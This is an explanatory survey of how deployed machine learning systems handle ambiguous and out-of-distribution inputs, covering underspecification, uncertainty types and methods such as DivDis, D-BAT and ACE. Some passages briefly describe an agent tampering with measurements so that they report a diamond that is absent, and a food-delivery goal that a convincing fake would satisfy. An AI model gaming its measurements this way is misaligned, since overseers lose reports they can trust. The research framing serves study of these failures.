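# Handling ambiguity and out-of-distribution inputs in deployed machine learning systems

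## Ambiguous cases, unfamiliar cases and when each can be handled

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. To build one, developers collect inputs such as photographs, have people label each one correctly, and run an optimization procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, and it learns in a similar way from demonstrations or from a score for each attempt. Training in the broad sense covers everything developers do before release to shape the system, including choosing data, using feedback from people and writing rules by hand. Deployment is the period after release, when the system works on inputs that nobody has labelled.

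Statisticians think of training examples as draws from a training distribution, the full range of inputs and labels that the collection method could have produced, each with its own probability. If the developers photographed farm animals only in summer, snowy scenes have a probability close to zero. Before release, developers usually test the model on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution but were not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good result on this test as a contract about average performance on future draws from that distribution. The contract does not cover inputs from outside the distribution, and because it covers only the average, the model can still get individual cases inside the distribution wrong.

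Deployed systems have trouble with ambiguous cases, which their training left undecided, and with out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, which their training never covered. Some cases are both. Distinguishing the two is still useful because a remedy for one often does not help with the other.

### Ambiguity in a concept, an input or an instruction

A case is ambiguous when two or more readings fit all the information the system has. The ambiguity may be in the concept the developers meant to teach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the data fit the concepts "cow" and "grassy background" about equally well. A network that labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel"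 does well in training but fails on a cow on a sandy beach.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in a pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but for two pictures of cows at the seaside, "cow" was not among its top five labels. They also trained a classifier on wildlife-camera pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% at those sites and 41% at nine other sites in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the rates to 8% and 20%, but the relative gap did not shrink, so scenery alone probably does not explain it.

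An agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical system trained to put food in a room, with feedback from a camera, a scale and a human observer. An object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the observer earns the same feedback as a real sandwich, so the training data cannot distinguish the goal of providing food from the goal of providing something that looks and weighs the same.

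D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs, because the choice among them is arbitrary. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records with trivial changes, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the starting point of the optimization). Held-out scores stayed level, but scores on tests aimed at particular weaknesses varied between copies. They distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves accuracy in training. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The best model for that training distribution would use the ink, so retraining from a different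 seed is unlikely to help.

The usual illustration of underspecification is a fable about tanks. An army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network passes its test on held-out photographs but fails completely on new ones. Someone then notices that all the pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures without tanks from a cloudy day. A network that detected sunshine would do as well as one that detected tanks on both the training photographs and the held-out ones, because they were taken on the same two days.

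*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects several decades of retellings, finds that they disagree on nearly everything, including the decade, the kind of tank and whether the feature the network picked up on was the weather. The first full version in print appeared in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. The story probably grew out of a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at a talk in the early 1960s that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion.

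The essay adds that a modern network would be unlikely to fail in this exact way, since developers routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks already trained on a million varied photographs. That seems right about brightness. The essay also accepts that biased data sometimes produce networks that fail badly in use, but its doubt that the problem is particularly serious or common is less convincing. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark of 124 types of misleading correlation, drawn from the errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o on real-world questions about images. The best of the 15 models tested scored 37.1%. A benchmark built from one model's mistakes will look hard, and the score does not show how often such mistakes occur, but it does show that training on very large and varied data had not removed them by mid-2025. Further training on synthetic examples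 of the problem raised accuracy to 78.4%, and accuracy also improved on correlations that the examples had not included.

An input can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees about the concept. A blurred photograph may show a dog or a fox, and a more precise definition of "dog" would not settle which. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) created handwritten digits with more than one plausible label and mixed them into a standard dataset of clear ones.

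Instructions are the remaining source of ambiguity, and they matter more now that people give systems tasks in ordinary language. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country, though the answer depends on it. The paper cites a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries contain ambiguities like this. The user may also leave the task itself unclear, so that the system first has to work out what kind of answer to give.

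### Unfamiliar inputs

An OOD input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or too rare there for the model to learn. Distribution shift means that the inputs in deployment as a whole, or the right answers to them, differ from those in training. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the absence of shift as P_train(X, Y) = P_deploy(X, Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the right label for a given input, stays the same. For example, a classifier that learned from photographs of dogs on grass might receive one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Under semantic shift, P(Y | X) changes, often because a new category has appeared, such as foxes in the inputs to a classifier for cats and dogs.

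Distribution shifts have ordinary causes. People who collect handwriting samples may discard illegible characters, which then appear among the deployed model's inputs. Conditions also change after data collection ends. For example, renewable energy and a changing climate can make a model that predicts electricity demand from past records less accurate.

An input can be ambiguous, OOD, or both. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous but not OOD for a classifier trained on many such digits. A sharp photograph of an airplane is OOD but not ambiguous for a classifier of cats and dogs, because it clearly shows an airplane and the classifier has no label for that. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may still answer "cat" or "dog" with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates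 cats from dogs. The cow on the beach is both OOD and ambiguous for a classifier that learned only from cows on grass, because the scene is new and the two concepts that fit the training data now give different answers.

A single confidence score can fail to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on their mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, then gave them pictures of clothing. They measured the entropy of each output, which is high when a network spreads its probability evenly over the labels. Entropy was high for ambiguous digits, but for the same item of clothing it could be anywhere from low to high, depending on the network. A system that asked for help only when entropy was high would ask about the ambiguous digits but might still label a picture of a shoe as a digit without asking.

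### What more data can and cannot remove

Textbooks distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as data accumulate, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves and does not shrink. The uncertainty about the halfway digit is aleatoric, since a million more digits would not reveal what its writer meant.

The cow fits this division badly. More photographs of cows in pastures would never show which concept the developers had in mind, yet one labelled cow on a beach would. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with a small example. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1 the label always equals J, a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system must predict a label in region 1. The standard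 measure splits the average uncertainty about the answer Y, given the data D, into two terms:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

H(Y | J, D) is the uncertainty that would remain if J were known, and here it is zero. I(J; Y | D), the information J provides about the answer, is the epistemic part. It equals log 2, or one bit, however many region 0 examples D contains, because nothing in region 0 depends on J, but a single label from region 1 reduces it to zero.

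Young therefore proposes three classes: uncertainty that no data can remove, uncertainty that more of the same data can remove, and uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove. The boundary between the last two is gradual. If a small share η of the training data comes from region 1, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. When one example in 10,000 comes from that region, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after the first 5,000 examples. Rare cases are nearly as hard to learn by passive collection as absent ones, so developers do better to search for them. A real network would usually need more than one picture of a cow on a beach, but the same principle applies.

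Whether uncertainty is irremovable also depends on what the system can observe. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a model that tracks more of the hidden variables can learn structure in what had looked like noise. Radioactive decay is an exception, because physical law rules out certainty for any model. The ability to ask questions also matters. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the uncertainty about the missing country in the Harry Potter question is irremovable for a system that must answer at once, but easily removed by one that can ask. They conclude that whether uncertainty is labelled irremovable depends partly on what the modeller intends to do about it. For system builders, asking which action would remove the uncertainty, and when someone could take it, is more useful than classifying it.

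### Before deployment and at run time

Before deployment, developers have time to look for different concepts that fit the data, and they can ask the people who know which one was intended. They can also gather examples from new places and write rules for cases they foresee. Clarification is information from a person about which interpretation was intended, whether it comes before deployment or during use.

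Run-time handling starts with detecting uncertainty. The system can then act on its best guess, ask someone, abstain (decline to answer or act), or use a fallback, which is a default action that the developers judged safe for when the system is unsure and no help has come. Some of these steps require a person to answer, decide or take over.

| Source of the doubt | Example | Before deployment | At run time |
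|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | "Cow" or "grassy background" | Ask which was meant; label cows on beaches | Flag inputs on which the rival concepts disagree |
| A single input | A digit between 4 and 9 | Arrange for better inputs, such as sharper scans | Ask, take a second look or abstain |
| An instruction | A film's release date, with no country | Choose a default reading; train the system to ask | Ask the user, or state the assumption made |
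| An unfamiliar input | An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier | Collect examples, if someone thinks of the case | Detect it, then abstain or fall back |

Work at each of the two stages helps the other. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk for a general audience, gives the example of a classifier that learns the concept "cat" from house cats and dogs and is then shown a wild cat. If the classifier could report that the case is ambiguous, people could intervene immediately. They could also collect training data to fill the gap the report exposed, so the next version would have one fewer ambiguity to report.

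Work before deployment could remove nearly all the hard cases and still leave a few that only run-time handling can catch. So how much run-time handling this work can replace and whether some must remain are separate questions. For instructions, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that some must remain. The ambiguity arises at the moment of use, because the user has left something out, so no amount of stored knowledge can remove it. Even so, run-time handling need not involve a person each time, since a well-chosen default may spare the user a question.

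### The 2016 agenda

The question goes back at least to *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The first of its eight problems, "inductive ambiguity identification", is how to train a system to detect cases that its training data leave badly undecided and to notify people of them. Induction here means inferring a general rule from examples. The name comes from an earlier agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, from 2014.

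Taylor and colleagues explain the problem with the tank story, which they present as a parable. In their version the network must tell Soviet tanks from American ones, although the 1992 article they cite has tanks and empty woods. They accept that a network will learn a boundary as simple as brightness. They want a system that can recognise that its data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and that asks the user about this gap only when necessary. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, lists the problem under the heading "Increasing safety by reducing autonomy". The drawback is that the system must wait for a person each time it asks a question.

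The agenda treats ambiguity and unfamiliarity as one technical challenge. Taylor and colleagues say that their problem differs only slightly from "robustness to distributional change", which Dario Amodei and colleagues had described the same year in Concrete Problems in AI Safety. Treating ambiguity and unfamiliarity together works well for the cow on the beach, because the new scene makes the rival concepts give different labels. It works less well for the airplane, because all of the classifier's candidate concepts might give the label "cat", and a check for disagreement would then miss the error.

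The agenda can be read either way on whether some cases must be left until run time. It aims for guarantees that would be extreme by ordinary standards, for instance that the system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. Yet it also describes the environment as "practically guaranteed to have regularities and dependencies" that the training data lacked. In one of its examples, an adversary learns that the tank classifier is in use and begins to disguise Soviet tanks as American ones. Photographs from before the release would not show the disguise, because it is a response to the deployment.

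## Finding what the training data leave undecided

Before developers can ask people which concept they meant, someone has to notice that the data support more than one. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a common epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the average number of days D that the person stays infectious. In the first weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. In their simulation, two pairs of values fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of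 D.

### Models that tie on held-out data

Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, so they leave far more room for ties of this kind. Write R(f) for the average error of a model f on the training distribution, and F for all the models that a training procedure could return. The near-optimal set is

F_ε = { f in F : R(f) ≤ ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that held-out examples cannot choose among the members of this set. Those examples come from the training distribution, where any two members give nearly identical answers. A larger held-out test would only measure the tie more precisely.

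Retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues show that models with nearly equal held-out accuracy can differ much more on other inputs. One experiment compared 50 separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On held-out images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger network with much more pre-training was more accurate on both, but its copies also varied more on altered images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images and 0.1 on clean ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the altered images.

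The pixelated images are a stress test, meaning a set of inputs chosen to probe one weakness. Other stress tests compare groups of people or change one detail of an input. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of a language model on sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and checked whether each copy rated them closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". All the copies scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test of sentence similarity, but the correlation between their ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The drawback of stress tests is that someone has to suspect the weakness first.

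Comparing the copies with each other requires less foresight. On ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed in varied settings, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of held-out ImageNet images from the same categories. Disagreement can therefore point to inputs on which the training data leave the answer undecided, and measuring it requires no labeled data. However, retraining from new seeds is a weak way to search the near-optimal set. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works, so if every cow in the training data stands on grass, every copy may learn to detect grass. The copies would then agree on the wrong label for a cow on a beach.

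### Why borderline questions miss the rival concept

Active learning can fail to find what the training data leave undecided. In active learning, the program selects the examples that people should label, usually the ones closest to its decision boundary, where it is least certain. Suppose the tank network of the fable has learned to detect brightness, and its pool of unlabelled photographs comes mostly from the same two days. It will select pictures of middling brightness, and their labels will help it place the threshold between bright and dim more exactly. A picture of a tank under a black sky would expose the mistake, but the network won't select it because it lies far from that threshold, where the network is confident.

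In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) reproduce the problem with inputs of two numbers. The first number always determines the right label, and the second usually indicates the same label. When they fitted a classifier to such data, its boundary depended partly on the second number, which left a large region where the classifier was both wrong and confident. Queries near the boundary mostly returned cases that it already classified correctly.

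One remedy uses records of where each input came from, such as the camera or the region. It averages the model's uncertainty over all the inputs from each source, then requests labels from the sources with the highest averages. The model is somewhat more uncertain on average about inputs that break the misleading correlation, even though its uncertainty score for any one input is unreliable. This method improved accuracy on the rarer groups. But it refines a single model, so it may arrive at the right concept without anyone learning that there had been a choice, and it doesn't show a person two rival concepts to compare.

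### Training heads to disagree

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, sets out to produce the rivals. It needs the usual labelled examples and a second set of examples, without labels, from the setting in which the system will work. The network has one shared body, which turns each image into a list of features, and two or more heads. A head is a small final layer that reads those features and gives its own answer. Training minimises the sum

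Σ L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i)

where f_i is the i-th head and the two λs are weights that the developers set. The first term is the ordinary error on the labelled examples, and it keeps every head within the near-optimal set. The third is a safeguard that stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image.

The middle term does the separating. It is the mutual information between two heads' answers to the unlabelled images, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

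L_MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) p₂(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, and p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head separately. The sum runs over all combinations of predictions and is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent.

In the cows and camels example, the labelled pictures contain only cows on grass and camels on sand. The unlabelled set has four pictures, one for each combination of animal and background. Training on the labels makes both heads classify the cow on grass as a cow and the camel on sand as a camel, but the labels don't determine how either head classifies the cow on sand or the camel on grass.

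If both heads classify by the background, they both answer "cow" for half the pictures and "camel" for the other half, so the mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, each combination of answers occurs for a quarter of the pictures, and the mutual information is 4 × ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0. No other pair of heads that gives definite answers and fits the labels reaches zero. Minimising the mutual information therefore separates the animal from the background, although nobody has specified either feature.

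Lee and colleagues chose this term over a reward for disagreement because a head could earn that reward by reversing all of the other head's answers, which requires no new feature. In the example, reversing every answer gives a mutual information of 1 bit, so the term penalizes it as much as copying.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how far apart the heads' answers are. With made-up but typical probabilities, the ranking would come out like this:

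| Unlabelled image | Animal head: probability of "cow" | Background head: probability of "cow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Camel on grass | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Camel on sand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The background head is as confident about the cow on sand as about most other pictures, so checking its confidence alone would miss that image. Comparing the two heads puts the image at the top of the list, and a person's label for it would show which head is right about it.

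Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They removed every training picture in which the bird and the background did not match, so either one predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training reached 7.0% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, while DivDis reached 82.4% after a few labels were used to pick the better head. Two networks trained independently, with the better one picked in the same way, reached only 36.0%, which supports the suspicion that training with new seeds alone rarely finds the rival solution.

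The gain was much smaller on real chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a thin drain, and many X-rays in the dataset show patients who already have one, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the score from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues had also arranged the unlabelled X-rays so that exactly half of them showed drains. They could do that only because earlier researchers had found the problem with drains. Developers looking for an unknown rival would not know which feature to balance.

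### When the concepts seldom come apart

The share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival concepts give different answers matters a great deal. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the mix rate. It is 0.5 in the example with four pictures, but is likely to be lower in practice, with fewer cows on sand.

If 100 unlabelled pictures show 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass, the mix rate is 0.1. A head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background agree on 90 of the pictures, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The DivDis penalty is therefore no longer zero for the right pair of concepts. The heads could lower it by also disagreeing about ordinary cows on grass, and only their training on the labelled examples limits this.

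D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at the same time as DivDis, makes a more extreme assumption. It trains one model in the ordinary way, which usually learns the simplest feature. It then trains a second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. The penalty for each unlabelled picture is

−log [ p₁(cow) p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) p₂(cow) ]

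where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. It falls to zero only when the models disagree with full confidence. The ideal unlabelled set for D-BAT would therefore contain nothing but cows on sand and camels on grass, a mix rate of 1. Developers can reduce the weight of the penalty when ordinary pictures are present, but they need some way of knowing by how much.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, independently tested DivDis and D-BAT on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. They varied the mix rate, which is the share of unlabelled images where the digit and the vehicle indicate different labels. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from those values. In a simpler problem with two numerical features,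 they proved that DivDis at a mix rate of 1 finds a diagonal boundary that blends the two features, so a failed separation can produce a second head that matches no concept a person would recognise.

Daniels and colleagues propose ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which trains the heads to disagree only on the inputs where they are already most likely to disagree. The developers first choose a lower bound on the mix rate. While the heads learn from the labelled examples, ACE calculates for each unlabelled picture the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", p₁(cow) × p₂(camel), and the probability of the reverse. It picks the k pictures with the highest probability in each direction and trains the heads towards full confidence in those opposing answers. It repeats these steps during training, raising k from zero to the level that the lower bound implies.

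With 100 pictures and a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects five in each direction and applies no penalty to the other 90. The right pair of concepts can then achieve a penalty of zero, even if the true mix rate is higher than the bound. If the true rate is lower, ACE forces disagreement about some ordinary pictures. Daniels and colleagues prove that the right concepts minimise the ACE penalty whenever the bound holds in each direction, but minimise the DivDis and D-BAT penalties only at one mix rate each. They add that this property is necessary but not sufficient for success, since ordinary training satisfies it trivially and does not involve searching for a rival.

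They then compared the methods at mix rates from 0.1 to 1 on six image and text datasets in which two concepts always coincided in training. They scored each method by its accuracy on both concepts, relative to ordinary training.

| Method | What it assumes about the unlabelled data | Best results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | The concepts are statistically independent | Mix rate of 0.5 | Further away from 0.5 on either side |
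| D-BAT | The concepts always disagree | Mix rate of 1 | Lower mix rates; low median accuracy throughout |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | The concepts disagree on at least 10% | Ahead of all other methods at 0.1 | Accuracy falls as the mix rate rises |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | The concepts disagree on at least 50% | Ahead of all other methods at 0.5 and above | Mix rates below 0.5 |

Researchers rarely choose tests on which their own method performs poorly, but Benoit and colleagues' earlier results agree with the pattern for DivDis and D-BAT. ACE is also sensitive to the mix rate, but it has the advantage of expressing the assumption as a number that developers can set and check.

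ACE's lead was smaller on the original Waterbirds data, where some labelled pictures do break the correlation. With a bound of 0.5, ACE scored 70.9% on the worst combination and DivDis scored 67.7%, a gap well within the variation between runs. Ordinary training scored 51.1% and D-BAT 33.1%. ACE and DivDis differed more clearly in the other head, which should have learned the background. It identified the background correctly in 90.7% of pictures with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. This accuracy is useful even if nobody wants a background classifier, because people can more easily understand the choice between heads when each follows a recognisable concept.

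Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on something close to the sandwich problem in MIRI's agenda. In one benchmark, a model learns from examples in which several measurements correctly report whether a diamond is in a vault. In other examples, an agent may have tampered with the measurements, so they may report a diamond that isn't there. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on this benchmark and beat simpler methods on a second one, in which the examples are stories. The best method on both benchmarks looked for conflicts among the measurements, which ACE does not do. ACE might be more useful than that method if an agent tampered with every measurement consistently, because there would be no conflicts to find. *CoinRun* (2023) applied ACE to an agent in a video game.

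### HappyFaces and concept extrapolation

ACE is named after the broader problem of concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes this as extending a concept to circumstances in which the features that once defined it no longer occur together. The concept may have one clear successor or several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. When there are several possible successors, a system should produce the candidates before anyone chooses among them.

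*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a dataset that Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, built to measure that ability. Each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and non-smiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which features to separate. The test set contains equal numbers of each combination.

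The first score is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The second is average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30%. A low mix rate leaves the algorithm few conflicting pictures to learn from. Aligned AI reported that its method, unpublished at the time, reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the range. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. A score of 0.925 covers 70% of the distance from 0.75 to a perfect score.

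One reader commented that the task looks more like clustering than like handling unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labels to recognise two of them, and then try the two possible ways of assigning the rest. Another asked how the organisers would stop contestants from cropping the pictures to show only the face or only the word. Both comments show how much the design makes the task easier, since the designers chose two features, put them in different parts of the picture and made sure that they did not always match in the unlabelled set. Aligned AI replied with a more modest and more realistic aim. It intended the dataset as a toy version of a tool that would assist engineers who were already monitoring a deployed system and knew its subject.

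### What the methods need

All three methods need unlabelled examples in which the rival concepts give different answers. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass, a head that detects the animal and a head that detects the background will give the same answer for every picture. Benoit and colleagues found that both DivDis and D-BAT do no better than chance as the mix rate approaches zero. Labels do not necessarily help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers learners that have labelled data from several environments and look for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. If the misleading correlation does not vary between those environments, the right features can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

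This failure is hard to see because the heads would also be expected to agree everywhere if the data were unambiguous. Developers could test the method by planting a known ambiguity. They could add a small coloured mark to every labelled cow, scatter the same mark at random over the unlabelled pictures, and see whether one head learns the mark. If none does, agreement about the original pictures is little evidence that the data are unambiguous. If one does, the method can find at least one rival that was present, though it still cannot find a rival that the unlabelled pictures never separate.

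Two newer approaches look for evidence elsewhere. *UNMASK* (2026) searches a text classifier's training data for attributes that change the probability of a label, then tests which ones the trained model relies on. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses what a language model learned before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning examples all share a trait unrelated to the task, such as the voice of a particular persona, the earlier model should assign a low probability to the trait and task appearing together, which should produce an unusually strong training signal. This assumes that the trait and the task were independent in the earlier data. The assumption probably fails for cows and grass, since most photographs of cows on the internet show them on grass too.

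A wrong guess about the mix rate is easier to notice. If ACE has to find ten conflicts and only three exist, some of the pictures at the top of its list will be ordinary cows on grass, and the people labeling them will see that they show no conflict. Developers can also run ACE with several lower bounds and check whether the penalty on held-out examples rises, as it should once the bound exceeds the true rate. Daniels and colleagues found this signal very strong on artificial datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones, but they set the cut-off with help from the true answers, which developers would not have.

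The number of heads is also a guess. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network could use hundreds, since each curve of each digit predicts the label, and the unlabelled data determine which of these features make conflicting predictions. Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on a test by Damien Teney and colleagues in which each image is a grid of four small pictures, each of which predicts the label perfectly. With two heads, DivDis learned the easiest feature well, with 98.1% accuracy, and the second easiest poorly, with 66.5%. With four heads, accuracy on the second easiest rose to 75.1%, but the hardest feature reached only 53.4%, barely above chance, although networks trained on it directly reached 68.7%. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from more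 than two heads in their experiments, so adding heads does not reliably solve the problem.

The network must also be able to represent the intended concept and be reasonably likely to learn it. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best combination of architecture and pre-training with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 points. With the same labelled data, they could choose unlabelled data that made one architecture succeed and another do no better than guessing, or choose different unlabelled data that reversed the result. Their experiments assumed that someone would always pick the best head, but this does not help if none of the heads has learned the intended concept.

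If none of the heads has learned the intended concept, none will fit people's labels for the disputed pictures well. The same happens when there are too few heads, so developers who see it should try both more heads and a different pre-trained network. They will miss the warning if they just keep the highest-scoring head, because one head always scores highest, even when all of them fit poorly. Heads can also disagree for irrelevant reasons, which Daniels and colleagues list as a basic limitation of ACE. They may separate on image quality or some other accident of the unlabelled set while still fitting all the training labels. The disputed pictures then have nothing in common that bears on cows or camels, and a person who looks through them cannot tell what they are being asked to decide.

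## Resolving ambiguity before deployment

When the disputed inputs share a recognisable feature, as images of cows on sand do, developers can often resolve the ambiguity before release. They have four main options, which suit different cases.

Developers can label some of the disputed inputs. For example, a person can label a picture of a cow on a beach as "cow". This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing what went wrong, because the label penalises a model that relies on the background even if nobody has noticed that it does. However, the unlabelled data must already contain such pictures.

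If too few examples separate the rival concepts, developers can collect or generate more. They might send a photographer to the coast, or have a simulator put objects in new places. This usually costs more, but developers can use the new examples to train a better model even when none of the existing models has learned the intended concept.

Some cases, such as a car driving off a cliff, are too dangerous or too rare to stage for labeling. Developers can instead describe or simulate the case and ask people what they would want, though people may misjudge a situation they have only imagined.

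Finally, developers can rewrite the rule that labellers follow. If half the labellers count a plastic cow as a cow, more labels will reproduce the split, but one sentence in the guidelines can settle the question for every later label. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case in which it is unclear whether the data or the rule was at fault. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings of its answers, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training data may have included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the ratings as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". If so, ratings of more harmful requests would have helped. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answers. In that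 case, more ratings under the same rule would have reinforced the problem.

### How few labels can be enough

Choosing between two trained heads takes much less information than training a new one. If one of them has learned the intended concept, a single correct label for a picture on which they disagree identifies it. If labellers independently make mistakes 10% of the time, one label selects the wrong head 10% of the time, the majority of three labels 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%.

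Lee and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using versions in which the misleading feature predicted every training label. They gave DivDis between 4 and 128 labels from the new setting and compared it with two methods that used the labels for fine-tuning. One added the labelled examples to an ordinary training set. The other trained a network normally, then refitted its last layer on a balanced set of the labelled examples. DivDis with 4 labels had higher accuracy on the worst group than either method with 128. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough to find the better head. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also trains on unlabelled examples from the new setting and the other two methods do not.

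DivDis needs fewer labels partly because people label the pictures at the top of its ranking, where the heads disagree. A random sample may consist mostly of pictures on which the heads agree. If the heads disagree about 10% of the pictures, a random sample of four will include no disputed pictures 66% of the time. However, people can label a random sample before the heads exist, and even with random labels DivDis needed far fewer than the fine-tuning methods did.

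Developers can sometimes choose between heads without new labels. Lee and colleagues took a training image that both heads classified correctly and applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. One head depended on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could choose the right head immediately. This method would be less useful for competing features that occupy the same part of the image, such as an object's colour and shape.

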